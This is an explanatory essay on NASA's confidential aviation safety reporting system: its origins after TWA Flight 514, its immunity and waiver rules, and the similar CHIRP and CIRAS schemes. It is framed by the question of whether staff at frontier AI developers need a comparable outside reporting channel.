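# Confidential third-party safety reporting in aviation, and whether staff at AI developers need an equivalent

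## How a safety report to NASA works, and why NASA receives it

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a voluntary, confidential system for reporting aviation hazards and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) in the United States. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that licenses pilots and can fine them or suspend their licences. Pilots send in most of the reports, and others come from air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA removes the names, passes urgent hazards to whoever can fix them and publishes a selection of the rest. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and had received more than 2.3 million reports by its fiftieth anniversary, according to NASA (2026).

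Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether their staff need an equivalent outside body to which they can report safety problems in confidence depends on how the aviation system works, what it has achieved, and whether such a body would bring up risks that the developers' internal channels miss.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles Airport in Virginia because high crosswinds had stopped landings at National. The crew were at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out when the controller told them, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, "you're cleared for a VOR/DME approach to runway 12". On this kind of approach, the pilot steers by radio beacons and reads the lowest safe altitude for each leg from a printed chart. The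 controller gave no altitude. The crew took the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, a minimum that applied only closer to the airport.

The captain began to doubt the descent to 1,800 feet when he noticed that the chart set 3,400 feet for the leg from Front Royal to Round Hill, a waypoint still ahead of them. He discussed it with his crew and again decided on 1,800. The aircraft struck the west slope of Mount Weather, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 85 passengers and 7 crew. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, and traced that decision to air traffic procedures so unclear that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's responsibilities.

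In October 1974, about six weeks before the crash, another captain made the same descent toward the same runway, going down to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, and landed without incident. The crew realized they had been far too low only when they reviewed the approach on the ground. They told their airline, which the NTSB did not name. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United.

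United had opened an internal reporting programme that January. Pilots could report anonymously, and the airline promised not to punish anyone because of a report. After the October report, a United representative spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower. He understood that controllers would now give this clearance when a flight was about 30 miles out, and would follow the aircraft on radar if they had time. The airline also went through the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

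In NASA's account, United's pilots knew about the hazard but pilots at other airlines had no way to learn of it. The NTSB's record shows, however, that TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 to warn that pilots, controllers and inspectors needed to agree on what a clearance without an altitude allowed. TWA described the situation as potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. The US Air Force had also raised the matter with the FAA, and their correspondence continued until ten days after the crash. The board listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, which it had known about for several years, as a contributing factor.

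The crash is therefore good evidence for pooling reports across companies. United had one odd event and a chart that its other pilots could read, so it was reasonable to blame a slip by one crew. A file of similar events from several airlines might well have pointed to the wording of the clearance instead. On the morning of the crash, a pilot from yet another airline, cleared for the same approach a long way out, had asked the controller for a minimum altitude and then accepted a radar-guided approach. The crash is weaker evidence that telling an outside body is enough, since TWA had told the regulator in writing four years before.

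Nobody knows how many other crews had made the descent and not reported it. The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people withheld reports from both the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. These witnesses asked for a system that would give immunity to people who reported.

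### Why the FAA turned to a third party

The FAA started its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975. (The FAA now dates it to 30 April; *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law-review history by Eisenbraun (1980), gives 22 April; the circular announcing it came out on 9 May.) The idea predated the crash. In the early 1970s the Secretary of Transportation had put a task force of senior pilots to work on air safety, and one of its main recommendations was an incident reporting programme. It also concluded that such a programme would need to protect reporters' anonymity, and possibly give them immunity.

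Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions in the air. Pilots had supplied information for the study, thinking it was a cooperative effort, but came to believe that the FAA had kept the data from them and had manipulated or left out parts of it. Even if the FAA had acted in good faith, it would have had a conflict of roles, because it punished the offences it was asking people to report. The FAA has since said it recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

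So the FAA went to NASA, which had no say over anybody's licence and whose researchers at the Ames Research Center in California had been studying human error in flight for some years. NASA would receive and analyse the reports as an "honest broker", a phrase Eisenbraun quotes. The FAA then approached the main associations of pilots, controllers and aircraft operators one by one, offering immunity and anonymity. They agreed to recommend the system to their members on condition that the database held no airline's name and no make or model of aircraft. The FAA and NASA signed their agreement on 15 August 1975, and the system began operating in April 1976.

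Eisenbraun writes that the FAA had run its version for about a year "without result", while NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, whose data run to December 2023, puts the average in the first days of ASRS at about 400 reports a month. The comparison is more telling because the FAA's scheme was already confidential and non-punitive on paper, by NASA's 1996 account. But the associations' endorsement came at the same time as NASA's involvement, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Pilots may have trusted NASA, or they may have trusted their unions and associations, which told them to trust it.

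### The path of one report

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes an ordinary case in *Safe for Whom?*, a 2026 CircleID essay that holds up ASRS as a model for reporting AI failures. He was flying himself around California near Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports and which a pilot may enter only with a controller's explicit clearance. The controller told him to remain clear, but another radio call covered part of the transmission. Accascina understood that he was cleared, and he clipped the corner of the zone. No harm resulted, but he had broken a rule that the FAA enforces, through the same sort of misunderstanding that had killed 92 people on Mount Weather, and he reported it to NASA.

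A pilot in his position fills in a form, now almost always online. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions. The general form, which NASA (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, has boxes for the class of airspace, the weather and light, the air traffic facility and any evasive action. The reporter then describes what happened in their own words. NASA estimates that the whole report takes half an hour.

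The identification strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and address. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time of receipt and returns it once NASA no longer needs it. The strip is the pilot's proof of having reported, and the FAA will waive a fine or suspension for many inadvertent violations if the pilot can show that they reported within ten days. NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

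Screeners check for those two exceptions first. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that governs the system, tells prospective reporters that NASA refers a report of a crime to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and a report of an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. No other report leaves NASA with a name on it. The early screeners did not look for breaches of the flying rules, Eisenbraun notes, so a pilot's report of cutting through a corner of Class B airspace without clearance would have gone no further than NASA.

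Two analysts read every report within five working days of receiving it. They give it a broad category, decide how much more work it deserves and look for hazards serious enough to pass on at once. NASA (2008) described the analysts as retired airline pilots, controllers and mechanics, together with private pilots and flight attendants, each with at least ten years of experience. That experience matters for a report like Accascina's, where the facts are trivial and the important question is how a competent pilot came to hear the opposite of what the controller said.

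If several people report the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. A controller who had watched an aircraft stray into the zone might also have filed a report, and the record would then include both sides of the garbled call. The analysts then select the reports that merit full analysis. Every report keeps its broad category, but only the selected ones are coded in detail and added to the public database, and the analysts may telephone the people who filed them.

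Coding lets researchers search the reports. The analyst assigns each event to one or more types in a fixed scheme, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains. A misheard clearance, for example, could count as both an airspace violation and a communication failure. A second person checks the codes before the record goes into the database.

During processing, NASA de-identifies the report by removing every detail that could show who wrote it or who is named in it. The analyst returns the strip and deletes its data, then checks the narrative for anything that could identify a person indirectly. This protects everyone in the report, so a pilot who blames a controller does not expose the controller. In 1980 NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving a report and to destroy the original within 45 days. It still destroys the originals, paper and electronic, and the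 only identifier on the finished record is a number that nobody can trace to the sender. Place names can remain, so journalists and researchers can look up what pilots have written about a particular airport.

NASA shares what it learns from the reports in several ways. The most urgent is the alert message, which NASA sends to whoever has the authority to deal with the hazard. This is an alert bulletin if time is short and a "For Your Information" notice otherwise. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference. In the early years, NASA issued an alert only if the report was credible, the risk came from something other than negligence, and a technically feasible remedy existed. NASA's figures for 2014 to 2023 add up to 1,556 alerts and some 928,000 reports, or about one alert for every 600 reports. The largest subject was airport facilities and their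 upkeep, with 389 alerts.

If a report has any effect, it is usually because people read it or study it alongside others. *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin that NASA has published since 1979, prints excerpts from reports as lessons for other pilots, and NASA counts more than 1.5 million reads a year. The public database has been online since 2006, and users have run over 420,000 searches on it. NASA's staff also answer requests from the FAA, the NTSB, airlines and journalists, and by the end of 2023 they had published 64 studies on subjects such as runway errors and crew communication. Accascina's report would hardly have led to an alert on its own, but it could have become a paragraph in *CALLBACK* or one case among many in a study of clearances that pilots misheard.

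### Confidential and anonymous reports

ASRS is confidential, although people often call it anonymous and the FAA's circular uses that word too. The recipient of a confidential report knows, at least briefly, who sent it and keeps the name from everyone else. NASA holds the name for as long as it needs it and then gets rid of it. United's 1974 programme allowed anonymous reports, whose recipient never learns who sent them.

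Because the reports are confidential rather than anonymous, an analyst who finds one unclear or incomplete can telephone the person who wrote it and add the answers to the final record. In 1979 NASA's analysts wanted to call the reporter for about 16 per cent of reports and reached about 70 per cent of those reporters, according to figures that Eisenbraun cites, so a conversation added something to roughly one report in nine. For a misheard clearance, the analyst might ask whether the pilot read the instruction back, whether the controller caught the error, how busy the frequency was, and what the pilot had expected to hear. Reporters seldom think to include these details.

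NASA also needs the name to return a dated strip to the pilot as a receipt. The pilot needs this receipt to prove to the FAA that he or she reported in time.

The drawback is that somebody at NASA knows the reporter's name for a time, and a leak or a legal demand could in principle expose it. NASA tries to keep that time short and keeps no record of the name afterwards. It also relies on exemptions in the freedom-of-information law to withhold personal details from anyone who requests them. The FAA's 2021 circular states that no breach of confidentiality has occurred under NASA's management. The FAA is an interested party, but pilots' groups would have had every reason to object loudly if they had known of a breach. NASA's record does not show how far the law backs its promise of confidentiality.

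### Volume, money and powers

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. In March 1996 it had received 2,568. In its anniversary bulletin of April 2026 it wrote that intake now generally exceeds 10,000 a month, though the month that it tabulated in the same issue, February 2026, fell short of that:

| Who reported, February 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
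| General aviation pilots | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Military and other | 672 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |
| Total | 8,846 |

Most of these reports no longer come to NASA straight from the person who wrote them. Airlines run their own reporting programmes and forward copies electronically, which saves their staff from filing twice. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed with the White House budget office in late 2025, gives upper estimates for a year of 107,100 ASRS reports forwarded by airlines, 18,660 filed online by the reporter and 240 on paper. On these figures, about 85 per cent of reports pass through an employer's system first. The reports ASRS receives from airline pilots are therefore mostly ones their company has already seen. Private pilots like Accascina and people at small firms with no programme of their own depend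 on the direct route, as several members of the public pointed out when NASA invited comments on the filing. This matters for any comparison with AI developers, because aviation's outside channel now gets most of its reports from internal ones.

The system is cheap. NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports, of which $2.84 million is for labour. That is about $24 for each of 126,000 reports. NASA's briefing gives the analysts' combined experience, over 600 years, but not their number. In 2008 their combined experience was about 390 years and the average was 35.5, which implies eleven analysts. If the average is unchanged, there are now about seventeen.

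In 2023, ASRS received 408 reports each working day. Two analysts screen each one, so the staff get through more than 800 readings a day before any detailed work begins. As a result, only a minority of reports are fully processed. The only figure for the share is old. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that about 20 per cent were fully processed, that about ten part-time experts did the work and that funding had been flat since 1997. NASA's latest briefing has no newer figure. The share is probably lower today unless the staff has grown as fast as the number of reports.

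The FAA funds ASRS and grants the waiver that gives pilots a reason to report, even though its own enforcement role made a third party necessary. NASA sets the policy and runs the system under an agreement that the two agencies last renewed in 1999. An advisory committee with members from NASA, the FAA, the NTSB and the aviation community meets periodically to review how well the system is working. The arrangement has lasted fifty years, but its independence depends on agreements between two government agencies and on the goodwill of the people who report. That goodwill is plentiful. NASA's call for comments in 2025 drew 640 replies, and NASA described their support as overwhelming, though people who respond to a notice about paperwork probably already care about ASRS.

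NASA cannot order anyone to fix the hazards it learns about. According to its own briefing, ASRS "has no direct authority to directly correct safety issues". It also does not verify reports; its alerts pass on what somebody wrote for the airport, the manufacturer or the FAA to evaluate. They often act. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA promised to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern running the wrong way. In other cases, the hazard remains after people report it. Ellis and Hicken (2026), in *‘Please do something’*, counted at least a dozen ASRS reports about LaGuardia Airport in New York over a two-year period, several of them about collisions that crews or controllers had narrowly avoided. In March 2026, after those reports, an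 airliner hit a fire truck on the runway there and both pilots died.

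## What protects a pilot who reports, and where the protection stops

Pilots often say that a NASA report gives them "immunity," a word that combines three protections from different sources. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the report as evidence against anyone (the use restriction). An FAA policy spares a pilot who reported in time from a fine or suspension, even if the FAA proves the violation by other means (the waiver of sanction). A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, prohibits airlines and aircraft manufacturers from punishing employees who report safety violations (anti-retaliation protection). A pilot can lose one of these protections and keep another. The statute doesn't protect a private pilot like Accascina, who has no airline employer.

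### The use restriction

Under a one-sentence regulation, the FAA may not use a report sent to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. Reynard quotes the regulation in full in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which he wrote in about 1995 as director of ASRS. Without the clause about derived information, an inspector who somehow saw a report could use it to find the radar recording of the flight and build a case on the recording alone.

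The FAA reads the regulation as covering enforcement under Part 91, its general operating rules, but in its 2021 circular it promises the same protection in all enforcement. It also promises not to ask NASA who filed a report or who appears in it. NASA keeps the pilot's name from the FAA, and even if the name got out, the FAA could not use the report for enforcement.

Neither safeguard covers the reports of crimes and accidents that NASA refers to other agencies. Reynard writes that NASA tells the reporter when it refers a report. NASA's reporting form has long warned people not to use it for accidents.

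The regulation restricts only the FAA's use of the report and does not mention employers. If the FAA learns of the same flight from a controller, another pilot or a radar record, it can investigate as if the pilot had not reported to NASA.

### The waiver of sanction

The waiver is for pilots whose violations the FAA discovers in this way. Reynard separates it from the use restriction in lawyers' terms: "use immunity" protects the information, while "transactional immunity" protects the person from punishment in exchange for it. The FAA's 2021 circular justifies the exchange by treating a report as the sign of a "constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent further violations. The pilot must meet four conditions:

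1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It involved no criminal offence, no accident, and no FAA action under 49 U.S.C. 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

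Even if a pilot meets all four conditions, the FAA may still make a finding of violation and waive only the fine or suspension. That finding then counts under the five-year condition, so a second violation three years later could bring a penalty even if the pilot reported it the next morning. According to King Air Magazine, pilots can file after every flight, contrary to a common belief that they may file only once every five years, but they can benefit from the waiver only once in that time.

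The waiver also has a weaker legal footing than the use restriction. It comes from a circular, which states that its own contents do not have the force of law. The FAA can revise a circular more easily than a regulation, and has issued seven versions of this one since 1975. The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme.

### One airspace violation under the rules

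Suppose a pilot in Accascina's position, with a clean record, clips the same corner of Class B airspace and the controller tells the FAA. The result depends on what the pilot intended, when they filed the report, and whether the aircraft hit anything.

| What happened | Can the FAA use the NASA report? | Can the FAA fine or suspend the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent, reported on day 8 | No | No |
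| Deliberate, reported on day 8 | No, unless the act was a crime | Yes |
| Inadvertent, reported on day 15 | No | Yes, unless the pilot had no reason to know of it before day 5 |
| Inadvertent, but ended in an accident | Yes | Yes |

In every row, the FAA can use the controller's account to find a violation. The pilot who cut the corner on purpose to save a few minutes loses the waiver but keeps the use restriction, so confessing to NASA does not add to the case against them.

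The pilot who reported on day 15 may be in time if they had not noticed the mistake. If they first learned of it from an inspector's call on day 12, the report is in time, provided they could not reasonably have known earlier. Until 2011 the ten days ran from the event itself. Martin, in *Time to file a NASA report*, explains that this was unfair to pilots who strayed into a zone without realising it, because they might first hear of it from an inspector several weeks later, after the deadline had passed. Many FAA officials gave such pilots the waiver anyway, and the FAA's 2011 circular made this official policy.

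A pilot loses both protections after an accident, even if the error was innocent. Reporting the accident to NASA can then hurt the pilot, because the FAA gets a signed account of the mistake.

### What counts as inadvertent

A pilot can appeal an FAA penalty to an administrative law judge at the NTSB, and then to the Board. Shackelford's *NTSB Rejects ASRP Waiver of Sanction for D.C. ADIZ Incursion*, a law firm's account of a flight into the air defence zone around Washington, describes the Board's standard for "inadvertent" as strict. The Board may decide that a pilot who showed poor judgment acted deliberately, even if the pilot believed they were taking the safest course.

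The Board illustrates the test for inadvertence with a cup of coffee. Someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup has spilled it inadvertently, but someone who leaves it balanced on the edge of a table has made a choice, whether or not they wanted it to fall. Conduct can therefore fail the test without being deliberate in the ordinary sense, and Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* reports a case in which the Board reached that result. Yodice's *Legal Briefing* describes another, in which the Board refused to call a pilot's flight into cloud inadvertent, partly because the pilot could have foreseen it. The FAA's circular does not mention foreseeability.

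Accascina's case could go either way on this test. Because he sincerely believed he had clearance, his error resembles the knocked cup. But a strict judge might say that he chose to fly on after hearing half an instruction, when he could have asked the controller to repeat it.

Yodice, whose firm advises members of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says that pilots seldom lose the waiver, but AOPA's *ADIZ vs. ASRS* mentions a 240-day suspension among signs that the programme might be faltering. Lawyers tend to write about surprising cases, so a few refusals in their columns are compatible with Yodice's view. Reporting can be worthwhile even if a waiver is not certain, because a report cannot count against the pilot unless it concerns a crime or an accident, and a pilot who does not report has no chance of a waiver.

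### Protection against the employer

An airline pilot may fear the chief pilot more than the FAA, and neither the use restriction nor the waiver binds an employer. This gap matters for any comparison with AI developers, whose staff hold no licence for a regulator to suspend. In aviation, protection against employers comes from the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (AIR21), which Congress wrote separately from anything involving NASA.

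The statute covers employees of airlines and aircraft manufacturers, and of their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. An employer may not dismiss them, or treat them worse in pay or conditions, for giving the employer or the federal government information about a violation of FAA rules or federal aviation safety law. The statute also protects people who testify or help in a proceeding about such a violation. It does not protect employees who deliberately broke a safety rule without the employer's direction.

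A mechanic who tells the FAA that an airline is skipping a required inspection, and loses his job a month later, has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which has 60 days to investigate. He must show that his disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The airline can defeat the claim only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, a higher standard of proof than he has to meet. If he wins, the department must order the airline to reinstate him with back pay and compensation, and he can ask for his legal costs. The airline's objections do not delay his reinstatement. The FAA investigates only the skipped inspection. The Labor Department's safety agency, OSHA, decides whether the airline retaliated, according to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*.

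This protection is for whistleblower disclosures (reports meant to hold someone to account or make them stop), and it fits ASRS awkwardly. The statute concerns violations and alleged violations. A pilot who reports a badly drawn chart or a confusing taxiway marking may not have alleged one, and according to AOPA about 42 per cent of ASRS reports have nothing to do with infractions. The statute refers to the federal government, which includes NASA, but does not name NASA. It also forbids punishing a pilot for the report but not for the mistake, so an airline that learns from a controller that a crew strayed off its clearance may be able to show that it would have disciplined them even if they had not reported.

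NASA's secrecy is the better protection when the employer never learns that a report exists, because nobody can retaliate against an unknown author. But most ASRS reports now reach NASA through the employer's own system, so NASA's secrecy can't hide them from the company. Those reporters depend on the statute and on whatever their airline has promised them.

### The dispute of 1979

The waiver used to be much broader. In its 1975 circular, the FAA justified it by the same fear of punishment that witnesses had described to the NTSB, and added that people who did report had not always given useful information. Reynard says the FAA offered the waiver without a specific request from the aviation community. Under the 1976 terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in the event, including people who had not known about the report. If an inspector forgot to ask NASA within 45 days whether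 anyone had reported, the waiver applied by default. It excluded accidents and crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it had independent evidence. The FAA's examples of such conduct included buzzing people or buildings and knowingly flying a substantially overweight aircraft.

In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver. NASA would still receive the reports and keep the names secret, but the FAA would punish any violation it learned about from other sources. Eisenbraun gives a detailed account of the dispute that followed.

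Bond complained mainly that the waiver had crippled enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 actions against airline pilots and had to abandon another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. Enforcement against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22 per cent while traffic grew. He also objected that the waiver was being abused, since at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He was not much worried about losing reports, because his regional directors had told him unanimously that ASRS had produced nothing significant that the FAA did not already know, and six in ten reports of human error came from somebody other than the person who had erred.

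The pilots' and controllers' associations accepted that some people abused the waiver, but said that the designers of ASRS had expected this and that none of the abuses had involved an accident, an injury or a death. ASRS managers examined a sample of the FAA's enquiries from 1978. Of about 3,300, only 175 matched a report on file. In 21 of those 175, the waiver did not cover the conduct, so the FAA could have pursued the case, but its staff apparently did not know the rules. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that 28 per cent of the halted cases had stopped because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for querying NASA. He called that an administrative fault that a minor change could fix.

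The two sides' figures are compatible. Bond counted airline pilots, whose associations and employers were the most likely to tell them to file, while the managers counted enquiries of every kind. A waiver could block one case in twenty overall and one in four against airline pilots. But Burton's figure means that Bond could fairly blame the waiver for less of the damage.

Much of the opposition rested on a misunderstanding. Under Bond's proposal, NASA would still have withheld the reports, but the head of the largest airline pilots' union said that nobody would describe an incident and then have the FAA build a case on the description. Burton asked whether, even if the FAA explained the difference between the secrecy of a report and a waiver of punishment, the average pilot, already suspicious of the FAA, would understand it and keep reporting. Bond had made pilots harder to convince by acting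 before the system's advisory committee had finished its evaluation and by ignoring its advice.

After a House hearing on 3 April, Bond agreed to negotiate. The compromise took effect on 1 July 1979, and its terms have since loosened a little.

| Term | 1976 | July 1979 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the waiver | Everyone involved, if anyone reported | Only a person who proves that they reported | Same as 1979 |
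| Deadline | 5 days, or 15 if NASA had notice within 5 | 10 days from the violation | 10 days from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known |
| Earlier violations | No limit | None since the programme began in 1975 | None in the previous five years |
| After a report | The FAA drops the case | The FAA may continue and find a violation | Same as 1979 |
| Use restriction | A promise | A regulation | A regulation |

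The FAA's 1979 circular thus gave pilots less protection from punishment but more secure protection for what they wrote. Reynard thought this trade had probably saved ASRS, because keeping the broader waiver would eventually have led to the end of both the waiver and the system. He was a NASA official who depended on the FAA's support, and nobody can test his claim, but Bond's willingness to act alone makes it plausible.

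### What happened to the number of reports

Eisenbraun, writing a few months after the change, feared that some pilots would stop reporting, especially those with an earlier violation who could no longer earn a waiver. He thought the total number of reports might not fall, though, because a colleague's report no longer protected anyone else, which gave each person involved a reason to send their own.

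Reporting increased after the change. NASA had received over 17,000 reports by June 1979, or roughly 5,000 a year. Reynard put the total at over 297,000 by about 1995, an average of some 17,500 a year after the change. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives 32,000 a year by the late 1990s, and NASA (2016) counted 92,228 in 2015.

These figures show that narrowing the waiver did not ruin the system. They could hide a dip in the first months, and they are weak evidence of how much the waiver matters, because pilots never lost it entirely. Later growth also had other causes, especially once airlines began forwarding their own staff's reports. The count also rises when several people report the same event, even though the extra reports don't reveal another hazard.

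Pilots' groups had already seen immunity withdrawn entirely. The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971 but withdrew immunity after about a year. Reports fell sharply, and the FAA ended the scheme because too few arrived to be useful. This suggests that a waiver of punishment matters, but the FAA received those reports itself, and pilots' distrust of the agency may also have contributed to the fall. Bond, by contrast, would have left the names with NASA. Reynard believed that a system could conceivably start without a waiver, but that the bar on using reports was essential. No one has run ASRS without a waiver to test this.

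### Just culture and the charge of excusing carelessness

Safety specialists call the principle behind these rules "just culture". Under it, an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes that a trained and competent person can make, but it does punish recklessness, deliberate violations and sabotage. Unlike a "no-blame" culture, which would punish nobody, a just culture holds that an organisation should judge people's conduct regardless of how much harm resulted.

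Bond objected that a waiver was a loophole through which careless pilots could escape punishment, even for an offence committed in full public view. Eisenbraun adds that when lives are at stake, a few per cent of violators going free may be too many. The FAA's justification, that filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", is also open to doubt. A pilot who files on a lawyer's advice is being prudent, and one who follows Martin's advice to AOPA members to file whenever something happens may be filing out of habit.

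One reply is that punishment cannot deter an act that nobody chose. Fining Accascina would not have made the blocked transmission any clearer, but his account might help someone see why pilots mishear such calls. Frank Munley, a consultant to a consumer group, made this case in 1979, arguing that investigation would do more about human error than penalties that ignored intent. Reports can also be useful when pilots file them to protect themselves. When the advisory committee tested reports for relevance to safety that year, while the older, more generous waiver still applied, 97 per cent passed. The committee favoured the system and may have judged leniently, but the figure should have been much lower if pilots were filing large numbers of empty reports just for protection.

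The rules have also moved closer to Bond's position since he spoke. A pilot can use the waiver only once in five years, the FAA can record the violation, and the NTSB's coffee-cup test excludes a good deal of ordinary carelessness. The exclusions are now harder to reconcile with just culture than the waiver is. A pilot who makes two honest mistakes in five years can have their licence suspended for the second. If two pilots mishear the same clearance and one happens to collide with another aircraft, that pilot loses the waiver, and the FAA receives their report with their name on it.

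## How similar schemes in aviation, rail and medicine are built

Several other schemes share parts of the ASRS design but differ in who receives the report, who is not told the reporter's name, what the reporter is promised and by whom, and whether the scheme accepts concerns as well as events. An event is something that happened, such as Accascina's flight through the corner of a closed zone. A concern is a standing hazard, such as a roster that leaves cabin crew too tired to do their jobs. Someone who reports an event is often admitting a mistake to the authorities, while someone who reports a concern is often complaining about an employer, so the two need protection from different people.

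### CHIRP: a charity that takes up staff concerns

The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is a British charity that takes reports from people who work in UK aviation and from seafarers anywhere in the world. It is an outside recipient, meaning a body that receives staff reports but neither employs the staff nor enforces the rules. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, pays for the whole aviation programme and nominates one of the trustees. But the CAA has no access to the computer systems that hold CHIRP's reports, according to CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025).

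CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) advises staff to use their company's reporting system or the CAA's first. CHIRP expects to hear from people who fear retribution or who got nowhere through those channels. A programme manager grades each report for its safety value, and boards of volunteer specialists advise on what to do with it. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP removes the identifying details and raises the matter with the company or the CAA, and the exchange can last several months. CHIRP is a charity and cannot waive fines or suspensions, so it protects reporters mainly by keeping their names from colleagues, managers and the regulator.

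In one recent case, a cabin crew member reported that ground staff had tried to declare boarding complete while passengers were still queuing between the aircraft door and the galley. Nobody was hurt and no rule was clearly broken, so a scheme limited to incidents might not have received the report. CHIRP raised the issue with the airline, which reminded staff of the standard procedure and changed its boarding policy to make such misunderstandings less likely.

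Britain's CHIRP received 477 aviation reports in the year to March 2025, 354 of them from cabin crew and 52 from commercial flight crew. NASA's ASRS received 4,695 from airline pilots in February 2026 alone, about a thousand times CHIRP's monthly rate from commercial flight crew. Britain's smaller fleet explains little of that gap. American airlines forward their own staff's reports to NASA in bulk, and American pilots receive a waiver for reporting, whereas CHIRP's reports come mostly from people the ordinary channel has failed.

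CHIRP's aviation programme appears to cost about £500 a report, against about $24 at NASA. The CHIRP figure comes from its minimum reserve of £60,000, which covers three months' running costs and so implies about £240,000 a year. CHIRP's staff, who filled the equivalent of 2.2 full-time aviation posts in 2023-24, act for individual reporters and chase replies, which NASA's analysts seldom do.

CHIRP now receives fewer reports. It averaged 797 aviation reports a year in the five years before the pandemic, and reports from flight crew nearly halved between 2023-24 and 2024-25. The charity has said it does not yet know whether this is worrying or reassuring. The fall could mean that airlines have become better at listening, or that pilots have forgotten CHIRP exists or no longer think reporting is worth the trouble.

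Low numbers of reports from particular trades are just as ambiguous. CHIRP attributes the few reports from air traffic controllers to mature reporting systems inside their companies, but suspects that engineers, who also have strong internal systems, are reluctant to report to anyone outside. Ground handlers change jobs often and have little reason to take the risk of reporting. Those at Luton and Heathrow airports responded enthusiastically to a CHIRP campaign, but the number of reports hardly changed.

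Cabin crew have for years sent CHIRP more reports than any other group, partly because many of them write to ask whether a roster is legal. In 2023-24 CHIRP accepted 489 safety reports and rejected 63 others. The rejected reports concerned pay and conditions or personal quarrels, had no safety content, or were incomplete and CHIRP could not reach the writer. Any scheme that takes concerns about employers will have to separate safety concerns from other grievances in this way.

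It is harder to establish how often a report leads to a change. In 2024-25 CHIRP raised 69 aviation reports, about one in seven, with companies or the regulator. Near the end of that year it began to record the changes that followed, and it had noted three. One airline gave crews more time to reach the aircraft after reporting for duty. Another recognised that calls from its duty pilot during a delay could put pressure on a crew. A third company took remedial action after a report that an aircraft had flown with entries still open in its technical log. Three is a minimum, because the tracking had only just started and the boarding case suggests that it missed some. These results also come from CHIRP itself, which depends on grants and has reason to want to look effective.

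The maritime programme followed up a larger share of its reports. CHIRP raised 73 of the 300 reports that individual seafarers sent it. It also approached 15 flag states, the countries where ships are registered, and says that all but two acted on its concerns. CHIRP has no official connection with any flag state, so it relied on persuasion.

CHIRP tells the regulator more about companies than ASRS does, since the ASRS database names no airline. It sends the CAA consolidated assessments of particular companies (17 in 2023-24) to inform the CAA's audits. The CAA can then direct inspectors to a firm whose staff keep complaining about fatigue, and CHIRP says some companies changed their practices after such inspections. This can expose reporters at small firms, where only a few people could have raised a given concern. If CHIRP cannot disguise a report well enough, it leaves the report out of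 its newsletters and describes the general issue in an editorial instead.

### CIRAS: when the employer has already heard

Britain's railway equivalent is CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service. Companies join as members, and CIRAS passes a worker's concern to the company that can deal with it, even if that is not the worker's employer. A track worker can therefore raise a hazard with another firm whose equipment or staff create it.

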